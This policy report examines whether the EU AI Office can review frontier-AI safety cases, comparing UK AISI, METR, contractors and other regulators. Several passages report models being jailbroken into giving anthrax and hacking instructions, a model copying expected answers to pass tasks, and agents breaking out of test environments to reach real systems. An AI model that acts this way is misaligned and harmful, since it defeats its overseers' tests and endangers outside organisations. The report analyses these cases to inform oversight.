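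UK AISI's hiring process isn't especially short either. Applicants for the August post faced a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. But the institute reviewed applications as they arrived, and at least half of the eight openings it listed in October were open invitations to express interest. Recruiting this way lets an organisation hire a rare specialist when one becomes available, without waiting for the next formal competition.

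However, UK AISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. In May 2026 it had only an interim director. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September, for personal reasons. By October the institute was also inviting interest in the post of research director. With 100 technical staff, it can keep testing through such changes more easily than a unit of 38 could.

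### What its tests have found

UK AISI's best-known test of 2026 is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round.

A long chain is a much harder test than 32 separate exercises, because one failure can stop the attack. Suppose that every step is equally difficult, that the steps are independent and that the model cannot recover from a mistake. The chance of finishing is then

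P(finish) = q³²

where q is the chance of completing a single step. A model that succeeds at 95% of the steps would finish the attack only 19% of the time. To finish 30% of the time it needs about 96.3% per step, and to finish 60% of the time about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the success rate of a whole attack.

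A reviewer should not treat the change from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 as proof that the model had become twice as good, because ten attempts are too few to show how much it improved. At the 95% confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%. If the true rate had been 45% both times, two rounds of ten would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

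The first result was still enough to refute a strong inability argument, in which a developer claims that Mythos Preview cannot carry out a long attack on a network like this one. One genuine success shows that such an attack is possible, whereas a developer would need hundreds of failures to show that success is rare. Whether the model could do the same to a real company depends partly on how well that company monitors and defends its systems.

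UK AISI also tests safeguards, which matter more as developers stop relying on the argument that their models are unable to cause serious harm. During a visit by the New York Times, four institute staff tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts until it provided them. In another test, the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

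A developer could reasonably reply that few criminals have the team's skills. A safety case can make this argument explicitly, for instance by claiming that an attack would take an expert a certain number of hours and that monitoring would detect it sooner. A tester can then check both the attack time and the detection time. If the developer claims only that its model refuses dangerous requests, these results suggest that a reviewer should not accept that claim.

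The institute's researchers have thought about what makes a good safety argument as well as how to test a model. They co-wrote the template for a cyber inability argument and the sketch of an AI control safety case that appeared earlier in this reference. The AI Office needs both kinds of experience, which are rarely found together.

UK AISI may know less about how developers train their models. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive this information, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies describe their methods only in general terms. A reviewer needs the details to assess an argument from trustworthiness, for example to check whether training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. The AI Office can demand these details by law, which gives it an advantage here over a much more experienced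 institute.

Better access would not solve every problem. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors warned in November 2026 of growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. For some claims about future models, then, even the best-equipped government testers do not know what evidence would be good enough.

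### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of UK AISI's. Within months of its founding, it hired Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But its budget is too small to employ anywhere near 100 technical staff.

The United States has a different advantage in that most of the leading developers are American. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* says Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. Politico's report relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. If the report is right, the US government was able to put itself ahead of Britain, even though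 the US testing centre is small and Britain's is the best-funded in the world.

Other agencies, whose budgets and staff are less visible, may do some of the American testing. The centre's $10 million is therefore a poor guide to how much the American government as a whole knows about these models. This makes little difference to the AI Office, which can't count on seeing the other agencies' work.

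### Institutes inside the EU

France's INESIA, created in early 2025, connects existing public organisations that work on AI evaluation and security, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria. It is the EU body most similar to UK AISI. Spain's AESIA, by contrast, is mainly a supervisor that checks whether AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, comply with the law.

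Every member state must appoint authorities to supervise AI products under the Act, so in time many officials will have experience like AESIA's. They will know how to inspect a company's paperwork and investigate complaints, which could help with completeness checks. But they will not learn how to draw out a model's ability to attack a network by inspecting products such as recruitment software.

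INESIA is more relevant because its member organisations employ security researchers and people who evaluate AI systems. But there is little public evidence that it can test the most capable models before release. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, while the EU took months to get the model tested.

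That comparison may be unfair to the French, because a team can't show what it would do in six days of testing if it has no model to test. But a team that has never had a model to test also lacks practice, which is one reason the gap is hard to close.

### METR and other private evaluators

METR has shown in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that it can find gaps in a written argument. It is better known for measuring a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In June 2026 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different time horizons, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

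To see why the scoring matters, suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task 20 times. It solves the task honestly in 8 runs and fails in 6. In the other 6, it finds the file containing the expected answer and copies it.

| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20, or 40% | Under eight hours |
| As success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Over eight hours |
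| By leaving those runs out | 8 of 14, or 57% | Over eight hours |

If the evaluator scores cheating as failure, a model that could have solved the task without cheating looks weaker than it is. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated is fair only if it cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't, and it may well cheat more when it is stuck.

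The right choice between these methods depends on the claim, so no formula can make it. If a developer argues that its model can't do a researcher's job, copied answers are not evidence that it can. If the developer argues that the model can't break out of a test environment, the most important result may be that it found and exploited a weakness in the test. An official who received only one of the three time horizons might not know that the others existed. Even the range between them would be a poor basis for a firm conclusion, because METR did not regard its June figures as robust.

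METR is a non-profit that relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. It negotiates access separately for each piece of work.

A few others specialise in particular risks. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme against their developers or users. SecureBio, an American non-profit, works on biological risks, and the security company Irregular tests models' hacking abilities. Redwood Research, which co-wrote the control safety case sketch, studies how to keep a model safe even if it is trying to do harm.

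Together, these groups cover most of what a Model Report has to address, but only thinly. Harmful manipulation, the fourth of the Code's named risks, seems to have fewer specialists outside government. UK AISI has a team working on it and has published a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

### Why so few people can do this

UK AISI gives away Inspect, its platform for evaluating models, and DSIT describes it as an international reference point. Any government could install it within a day, so test software isn't what holds newcomers back. They still need people who can work out whether the scores reflect what a model can do.

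People mostly learn to interpret test results by running tests that go wrong. An experienced tester may recognise that a model stopped early because of a badly worded instruction, or that a string of failures came from a broken tool. Much of this knowledge is never written down, so someone can read every published evaluation and still lack it. In the August advertisement, the AI Security Institute asked even a programme manager to have their own sense of what "good" looks like in an experiment.

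Evaluators need access to models to gain experience, but developers usually prefer testers that have already proved competent and discreet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that, before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised UK AISI early access. UK AISI used that access to gain experience, which gave the companies a reason to keep providing it. A new evaluator in 2026 has to persuade them without such a record.

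Newcomers can get around part of this problem by practising on models whose weights are public, which doesn't require the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A team could therefore learn a great deal about eliciting dangerous cyber abilities by working with models only slightly behind the best. It would learn less about testing a company's monitoring and access controls, which don't come with the weights.

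Pay affects who stays in the field. Some of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty". Those who see the job this way are likely to leave after a few years, taking their experience with them. The institute can replace them partly because it offers a good reputation, colleagues worth learning from and early access to models. A new organisation has to compete for the same people without any of these advantages.

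Secure computing adds a fixed cost for evaluators, because a developer won't hand over an unreleased model's weights or its most sensitive test results unless it trusts the evaluator's facilities and staff. A small evaluator can avoid this cost only by testing on the developer's own systems.

These causes reinforce each other, so money alone will not quickly create another institute like UK AISI. UK AISI reported about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and "over 100" more than a year later, despite a large budget. Because "over 100" is vague, growth may have been higher, but these figures don't suggest that qualified people are easy to find.

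### How independent are they?

Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". UK AISI and METR are independent in that the developers don't own them or appoint their leaders, but the developers still decide whether to give them access to an unreleased model.

| Organisation | Why a developer gives it access | What could end that access |
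|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A voluntary agreement | The developer's decision or pressure from the American government |
| METR | A voluntary agreement | The developer's decision |
| AI Office | A legal duty, enforceable since August 2026 | American export controls |

There is good evidence that UK AISI is willing to criticise developers. It keeps finding serious gaps in their safeguards, and while the institute still depended on those companies, its directors publicly questioned whether current safety methods will be good enough. It has also tried to avoid personal conflicts of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining, though it would have been worth far more had he waited.

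Dependence could still have subtler effects. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might drop a test that a company finds intrusive, or agree to keep a result private, and readers of the published work would not know. UK AISI keeps much of its research confidential and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Much of this secrecy is sensible, because detailed instructions for bypassing a safeguard would help criminals, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the institute's independence.

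UK AISI's lack of regulatory power may help it get candid information. Developers risk less by showing a flaw to a body that can't fine them, and the institute's red team works with companies to fix the flaws it finds. But without that power, it cannot stop a release, however good its tests are. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that testing before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

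The British government has considered a bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the AI Security Institute more independence from ministers, according to media reports described in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. But when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about giving the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

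In the autumn of 2026 it became clear that UK AISI also depends on a foreign government. One sign was the reported White House request. Another was the institute's confirmation, in a letter, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given the institute access to the first Mythos model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

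Narayan credited talks with the American government and the developers, and did not name every model the institute could test. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He is right to be cautious, because if the institute with the best relationships in the field can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its work, a regulator that relies on the institute's results can lose those results too.

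The results can still be trustworthy. When UK AISI reports that a model finished a 32-step attack, the finding is more believable because the developer had good reason to hope for a different outcome. A reassuring result needs more scrutiny, including checks on which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, and whether the developer excluded anything from testing.

### Everyone wants the same people

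Demand for these evaluators rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with continuing access, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The same month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for external auditors. New audit laws in American states will make some of this outside evaluation a legal requirement.

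Even a small number of hires could cause a shortage. If six companies each needed ten people with real experience of testing advanced models, they would need 60 in total, equal to more than half of UK AISI's technical staff. Developers can also pay auditors far more than a government can pay its employees. An audit firm that wants to enter this market quickly will probably start by recruiting from UK AISI, METR and the AI Office.

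Some audits won't need such people. An accountant or a security auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures or restricted access to its weights. But if a company uses an audit as evidence that its model is safe, someone involved has to understand the model. Without that understanding, auditors may produce reports that look like independent confirmation but only show that the company's documentation is complete.

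Britain is creating more competition for experts. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the country's 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving AI agents that have gone out of control. There is also a new £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the wider biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models. Biologists who understand AI were already scarce, and this programme will compete for many of the people who could review the biological section of a Model Report.

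UK AISI's workload is growing too. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Britain would offer the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. The institute also has to write proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Time its staff spend advising other governments or drafting standards is time they can't spend testing models for the British government.

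The shortage should ease eventually, since high demand gives young researchers a reason to enter the field and lets new evaluators find paying customers. But someone who starts learning in 2027 will need time and access to models before they can lead a difficult evaluation. The AI Office plans to fill its roughly 40 new posts that year, when developers, auditors and other governments will be looking for many of the same candidates.

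## Borrowing expertise from contractors, scientists and other governments

The AI Office can borrow much of the expertise it lacks. It pays contractors to build tests, can consult the 60 scientists on its Panel, and can work with other parts of the Commission and with foreign institutes. The Code of Practice also makes developers bring in outside evaluators. How useful each route is to the Office depends on how fast the help arrives and who controls it.

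| Route | How quickly it can help | Who controls the work | Deepest level of review it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Soon under an existing contract, about half a year for a new tender | The Office | Independent re-testing |
| Scientific Panel | Days for a narrow question, months for a full review | The Panel for alerts, the Office for work it orders | Desk review, or re-testing if the Commission appoints members as evaluators |
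| Joint Research Centre | Months for new research | The Commission | Re-analysis of data, in principle |
| National experts on loan | Months | The Office, while the loan lasts | Depends on the person |
| UK AISI and other foreign institutes | Days, if they have tested the model and may share the results | The institute, its government and the developer | Independent re-testing |
| Evaluators chosen by developers | Usually by the day of release | The developer | Independent re-testing |

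### The safety tender

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for "technical assistance for AI safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9.08 million when the Office first announced the tender. By July the estimate was €9.33 million, according to the Romanian listing *Belgia* (licitatia.ro, 2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

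The tender has six lots. The original budget set aside €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and for sociotechnical risks such as discrimination. The remaining €1.08 million was for software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, reproduced on a Lithuanian procurement site as *Belgija*, gives the contractors for the five risks similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and at what point a model becomes too dangerous. They build new tests for the Commission's private use, fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing risks. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents. On request, they carry out complex evaluations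 such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

The thresholds and the private tests should help most with safety cases. An independent threshold makes it easier for a reviewer to show that a developer's own risk tier is too lax. Private tests matter because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to do badly on them while leaving the dangerous ability intact. None of the listed tasks includes re-analysing a developer's own test records, so the Office has to do that itself unless it orders it as an extra.

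Two of the winning groups have described their contracts. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The Commission got specialists for this lot, though a general consultancy that is good at paperwork can easily win a public tender. FAR.AI will also red-team models for the lot on harmful manipulation.

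The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the Code. The project started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028, so the contractors had only about seven months before the Office's enforcement powers began.

The €9.33 million budget is small for so many tasks. Over three years, it comes to about €3.1 million a year, or 4% of UK AISI's annual budget. The CBRN lot gets about €600,000 a year for six organisations. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, that pays for four people. At that rate, a re-test that takes 15 person-months would cost nearly €190,000, so the contractors could run about three a year if they did nothing else.

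The American government budgeted more per year for a narrower job. According to HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, the standards agency NIST placed a one-year order in September 2025, worth up to $2.1 million, for cyber evaluation tasks. The EU's cyber lot has a similar budget, but the money probably has to last three years, and it also covers workshops, monitoring and red-teaming.

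### The Scientific Panel

The Panel gives the Office access to experts who do not work for developers. The European Commission (2025) said in its call for members that it would appoint them in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers. The Brussels Times reports that members serve for two years and have backgrounds in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, so not all of them will know how to test a model. They also advise national authorities.

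Article 68 of the Act requires Panel members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publicly declare their interests. These rules are stricter than those for outside evaluators, for whom the Commission only has to consider industry ties. They make the Panel's advice more credible, but exclude many of the people with the most recent experience of the leading models.

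If the Panel wants to demand documents from a developer, it must ask the Commission to do so under Article 91. The Commission may agree if the Panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. Members who suspect a flaw in a safety case therefore have to persuade the Office before they see the evidence, and then persuade a majority of the Panel before it can issue an alert. These requirements protect developers from speculative inquiries, but they also make it hard to show a "concrete identifiable risk" when the proof is in unpublished test records.

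Panel members' time is also limited. If each member could spare two working days a month, the Panel would supply 1,440 days a year, about as much as six or seven full-time staff. But that time would be split into a few days a month from each member. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent a total of roughly 78 working days on it. At two days a month each, six Panel members would need six and a half months for the same work, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

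The Panel is more useful for narrow questions. A virologist might need only an afternoon to say whether a laboratory task in a safety case is harder than the real-world step it represents. The Office would first have to identify this possible weakness in the case and ask a precise question about it.

Members whom the Commission appoints to run a full test would need time off from their normal jobs, and many would need engineers to help them.

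### The Commission's own scientists and national experts

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service, so the Office should find it easier to share confidential documents with the JRC than with an outside body.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of experts from around the world who worked on how to tell whether a model is general-purpose and whether it might pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission, their work informed its guidelines for developers. Their work should also help the Office respond to a developer that claims its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category.

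The Office and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) have also published a paper together in *Science* on how tests can provide meaningful information about risk without being too burdensome (JRC, *New paper in Science*, 2026). According to the European Commission, the paper presents this as a trade-off. Better tests take more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems, and each type of test has its own balance between these demands and the insight it provides.

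This matters when a developer objects that a test is disproportionate, for instance because the Office wants to repeat it with better tools. The Office can use the paper to explain that choice, but the paper does not show that the JRC can run such a test on a leading model. The paper grew out of an April 2025 workshop and appeared ten months later, which is normal for research but too slow for deciding what to do about a new release.

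Member states can also lend civil servants to the Commission as seconded national experts. Their home employer normally keeps paying them, which avoids some of the Office's difficulties with pay and slow recruitment. But few public bodies in the EU have tested the most capable models, so few have experienced staff to lend. France's INESIA network is the most likely source of such staff, but it needs them too.

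National authorities could help with inspections. A Council of the EU document on the Omnibus proposal describes a duty for them to assist the Commission, for example by carrying out on-site investigations, as they do in competition cases. The duty concerns AI systems, not models. Even if it covered both, inspectors copying files from a server would still need someone to identify the relevant ones.

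### Cooperation with UK AISI

UK AISI could help the Office more than any other foreign body. In March 2025 Thurnherr and colleagues distinguished four levels of engagement between the two and suggested uses for each.

| Level | What it means | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Both work on a problem together | Test released models jointly, recognise each other's results |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Agree who tests which systems |
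| Communication | Each informs the other, without expecting it to act differently | Share good practice on safety cases and their EU equivalent |
| Separation | Each works alone | Run tests that need sensitive information or special access |

The paper's conditions for separation cover much of what the Office most needs. Independent re-testing of an unreleased model usually requires special access, and test results on biological weapons are highly sensitive. The paper recommends keeping such work separate because every additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Britain can therefore share general lessons about how to review a safety case quite easily, but will find it much harder to share the test results that would show whether a particular case is right.

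Joint testing after release avoids part of this problem. Anyone can use a released model through its public interface, so the two bodies could compare their methods without passing on secrets. They would still need the developer's help to test the model without its safeguards. The brief also proposes paying researchers to spend time at both organisations. This may be more useful to the Office than exchanging reports, because testers learn much of what they know from mistakes that nobody writes up.

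Since March 2025 the Office has gained the power to demand access, and UK AISI has learned that it can easily lose the access it has. Britain's November 2026 offer to share the institute's expertise gives the Office a good opportunity to draw on it, but British ministers cannot promise access that American officials or companies control.

The law also limits what the Office can offer in return. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI does not regulate anyone, so it may not qualify. The Office and UK AISI could still exchange methods, and a developer could give both of them the same documents.

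Other institutes face similar limits. The Office attended the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and UK AISI has tested models jointly with Japan, Singapore and the United States. If the Office joined such tests, its staff would gain practice, but they might not see the models that worry them most, because the developer decides which models a voluntary test covers.

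### Evaluators that developers choose

Signatories of the Code must test their models for systemic risks and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test them. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and good information security. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

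The Code waives this duty if a model is "similarly safe or safer" or if a search for evaluators fails. Failed searches could become common because there are so few evaluators. Testing 30 new models a year for the four named risks would take 120 tests. At 15 person-months each, those tests would require 180 people working ten months a year. Even if a typical test took a tenth of that time, they would require 18 people full-time, which is a lot for a field of a few small organisations.

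The exemption is reasonable, because without it the rule would delay releases whenever the evaluators were busy. But a developer can also fail to find an evaluator because it offered two weeks of access and terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The Office should ask who applied, what the developer offered them and why it turned them down.

Even with an outside report, the Office has to check how much freedom the evaluators had. A report is stronger evidence if they chose the tests, tested the version that the developer later released and could publish their findings without the developer's approval. If the developer chose the tests, the report may show only that the developer scored them correctly. The Office may also have trouble getting the underlying data, because Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from developers but not from their evaluators, who may have signed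 confidentiality agreements.

### The case for relying on outsiders

No regulator can employ a leading expert on every subject. The Office might need a specialist in one family of viruses for two weeks a year, and hiring that person permanently would make little sense.

UK AISI also buys in help, even though it has more than 100 technical staff. In July 2025 it awarded Rethink Priorities UK a contract worth up to £5 million, for which 18 organisations had bid, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the British government's procurement site, Find a Tender. The contract's maximum value is more than half that of the EU's entire six-lot tender. The institute can also buy small pieces of work without a competition. A later Find a Tender notice records a payment of about £64,000 to SaferAI for a review of its risk assessment methods.

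The British example supports using contractors alongside staff, but not in place of them. UK AISI has staff who do similar work and can tell whether a contractor has done it well. The AI Office has a much smaller group, whose known strength is in cybersecurity.

### Can the Office judge what it buys?

Suppose a contractor delivers a biology test with 200 questions and proposes that any model scoring above 80% needs stronger safeguards. A new model scores 78%. Someone at the Office has to notice that, with 200 questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the test cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold. They also have to ask why the threshold is 80%, and whether a model that answers such questions well would help a beginner in a laboratory.

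A statistician can spot the first problem without knowing any biology, but spotting the second requires a biologist. Panel members could help if the Office knows it needs to ask them.

A buyer can also check a contractor's skill without being able to match it. The Office could have a team give several open models a hidden ability, then ask the contractor to find it without saying which models were altered. If five models were altered, a contractor that misses the ability half the time would have only a 3% chance of finding it in all of them. Food and medical laboratories undergo similar checks with samples whose contents the organiser already knows. The Office would need a few good engineers to prepare the models, but far fewer than it would need to run every evaluation itself.

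The contractors can also make the Office a better buyer of outside expertise. They hold their workshops with its staff, and the tests they build for the Commission can remain in use after the contracts end. But if staff only receive the finished reports, most of the practical knowledge will leave with the contractors at the end of 2028.

### Working for both sides

Evaluators who know the leading models usually learned about them by working with developers. One example is SecureBio, which describes its part in the CBRN lot as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre (SecureBio 2026). Its review of 2025 also reports major evaluation projects with leading developers and says it licenses its tests to several of them. *Latest from the FMF* says the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic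 and Google, supported the development of SecureBio's virology test.

SecureBio licenses its tests to developers, which gives it a commercial reason not to offend them, though it may still be scrupulous. It may also have trouble keeping the Commission's tests separate from those it licenses. If the same biologists write both, a developer could learn a good deal about the Commission's tests from the licensed ones.

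Excluding everyone with such ties would be worse, because it would leave the Office with evaluators who had never tested a leading model and whose findings a developer could easily dispute. The Commission can instead use a contractor that has not recently worked for the developer under examination, and keep the full records so that another expert can repeat the analysis. There are so few evaluators that the Commission won't always find one that is both experienced and free of ties.

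Contractors may also become reluctant to criticise the Office. Chloé Touzet, who advised it to concentrate on the most capable models, works for SaferAI, one of the Office's contractors. Her advice is sensible, but journalists and MEPs who want an independent view of the Office should know about the connection.

### Mistakes by outside testers

Expert testers can make serious mistakes. The security company Irregular was involved in misconfigured tests in 2026 in which AI models reached the systems of real organisations. A reviewer who looked only at the final score might never learn that the test environment was not properly sealed. The score might also be wrong, because a model with unexpected internet access can look up help or waste its attempts on the wrong target.

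If this happened in a test the Commission had ordered, the Commission would have to explain why its own safety work had harmed a hospital or a company. Before any such test, the Office should have a second team try to reach outside systems from the test environment. It should also require the contractor to watch the model's network traffic, stop the run if anything unexpected appears, and hand over the complete logs afterwards.

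These failures do not show that contractors are less careful than in-house staff, since OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and OpenAI has some of the best engineers in the field. The Office would need the same checks if it ran every test itself. But when a contractor runs the test, someone has to write those checks into the contract and have the technical knowledge to enforce them.

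### Data that cannot cross borders

American export controls delayed the EU's test of Mythos, and hiring an outside evaluator doesn't remove such controls. But American contractors such as FAR.AI and SecureBio might face fewer obstacles, because they could perhaps test a model on the developer's servers in the United States without the weights leaving the country.

The contractor would still have to send its results to Brussels. If American rules also covered the detailed results, it might be able to send only a short conclusion, such as that it found no serious uplift. The Office would then have paid for an independent re-test but would have less material to check than in an ordinary desk review. It would have to trust the contractor about as much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer, though the contractor has less reason to mislead it.

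The Office could reduce the problem by agreeing with contractors and developers before a test on what the final report must contain. Such an agreement would not bind the American government.

### Defending a borrowed conclusion in court

A developer that challenges a fine or restriction will attack the test behind it, and the Commission cannot defend that test just by citing its contractor's expertise. In a 2002 case brought by the drug company Pfizer over antibiotics in animal feed, EU judges held that an institution must examine whether the reasoning in an expert opinion is full, consistent and relevant. They also held that an institution that departs from the opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific level.

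The EU banned a Pfizer product against the conclusion of a scientific committee, and Pfizer lost its legal challenge. Authorities can therefore win such cases without the experts' full support, but they need staff who can explain why they disagreed. The Office could face the same situation if a contractor considers a model too dangerous, the developer's evaluators consider it safe and the Panel is divided. It could pay for a fourth opinion, but its own staff would still have to decide which opinion to believe and why.

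The Commission may have to decide quickly whether to use its emergency power to keep a model off the market, but a contractor may need several days just to get access and set up its tests. During those days, only Office staff who have already read the developer's safety case can judge it.

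## How other regulators built technical expertise

Bank supervisors, medicines agencies and nuclear inspectors also have to judge companies that know their own business far better than any outsider. They found their experts in very different ways, but most could draw on an existing profession. The AI Office can copy some of their arrangements, though it has far fewer people to hire from.

### Bank supervision: a thousand posts in two years

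After the 2008 financial crisis, the eurozone countries moved the supervision of their largest banks from national authorities to the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over in November 2014. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), the ECB began recruiting in 2013, published 113 calls for staff and attracted 25,000 applicants. By the end of 2014 it had filled about 85% of the 1,073 posts approved for 2015, and a year later about 96%. The auditors compared a sample of CVs with the job requirements and found that the new staff had the necessary skills.

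So an EU institution can hire specialists quickly. But the ECB sets its own pay scales and employment rules, while the AI Office has to use the Commission's. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, works under the ordinary EU staff rules and did much worse at hiring. Eunews reports that auditors found it short of qualified staff and not expected to be fully staffed until 2020. The ECB was also better known as an employer and had started earlier, so pay rules may explain only part of the difference.

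The ECB shared the work of supervising banks with national authorities. Each of the 129 banking groups it supervised in 2016 had a joint team of ECB and national staff. In March of that year, national authorities contributed the equivalent of 846 full-time staff to these teams and the ECB contributed 455. Team size depended mainly on how large and complex the bank was, averaging about 44 people for the top category of banks and about five for the lowest.

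If the AI Safety unit divided its 38 staff equally among ten developers, it would have fewer than four people for each. The EU's staffing of bank supervision shows how much it has been willing to spend on a risk it takes seriously, but not how many people the unit needs per developer, because supervising banks involves more work than reviewing models.

The auditors' main criticism was that the ECB had little control over the staff it borrowed. The ECB wanted national authorities to supply three-quarters of the people in the joint teams, which implied 1,209 staff, but in January 2015 they supplied 801. It then asked 12 authorities for more. Most offered some, but seven still fell short of what it expected. Some members of its supervisory board said they had never promised a number and had only answered surveys about their current staffing. The ECB also had no procedure for checking whether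 the people it received were qualified.

The ECB also misjudged its own staffing needs. It had based its estimates partly on how many people national authorities were already using, without working out what the new tasks would require. Four months after the ECB took over banking supervision, two of its departments asked for 117 more posts.

The ECB withheld many of the documents the auditors wanted, so the auditors could say more about staffing than about how well the teams supervised banks. According to Financial Institutions News, a later audit, published in January 2018, found that the resources for supervising banks in crisis appeared satisfactory, but that the ECB needed to get better at assigning staff to the most urgent cases.

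The AI Office could also set up joint teams, for example with staff from the organisations in France's INESIA network, and have each team follow one developer from report to report. It would need a written agreement on how many people each partner sends and what experience they must have. The ECB's hiring would be much harder to repeat. Europe had national bank supervisors long before 2014, and the ECB could recruit or borrow them. The AI Office has no such pool, so even 25,000 applicants might include very few with the right experience.

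### Medicines: paying national experts for their work

The European Medicines Agency relies heavily on outside experts but pays for their work. It can call on several thousand of them through national medicines agencies. When a company applies to sell a new medicine across the EU, the agency's scientific committee chooses two of its members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment. They usually come from national agencies, where colleagues help them examine the company's evidence. Other members can challenge their conclusions before the committee adopts an opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine.

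The European Medicines Agency had 1,035 staff of its own in December 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. That year it paid national authorities €234.67 million, or 39% of its revenue, for their assessments. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, this would pay for more than 1,500 people. Some of the money will go on overheads, but it gives national agencies a reason to hire and train assessors. The ECB's national partners had to pay most of the cost of the staff they lent, which may be one reason they were reluctant to send more.

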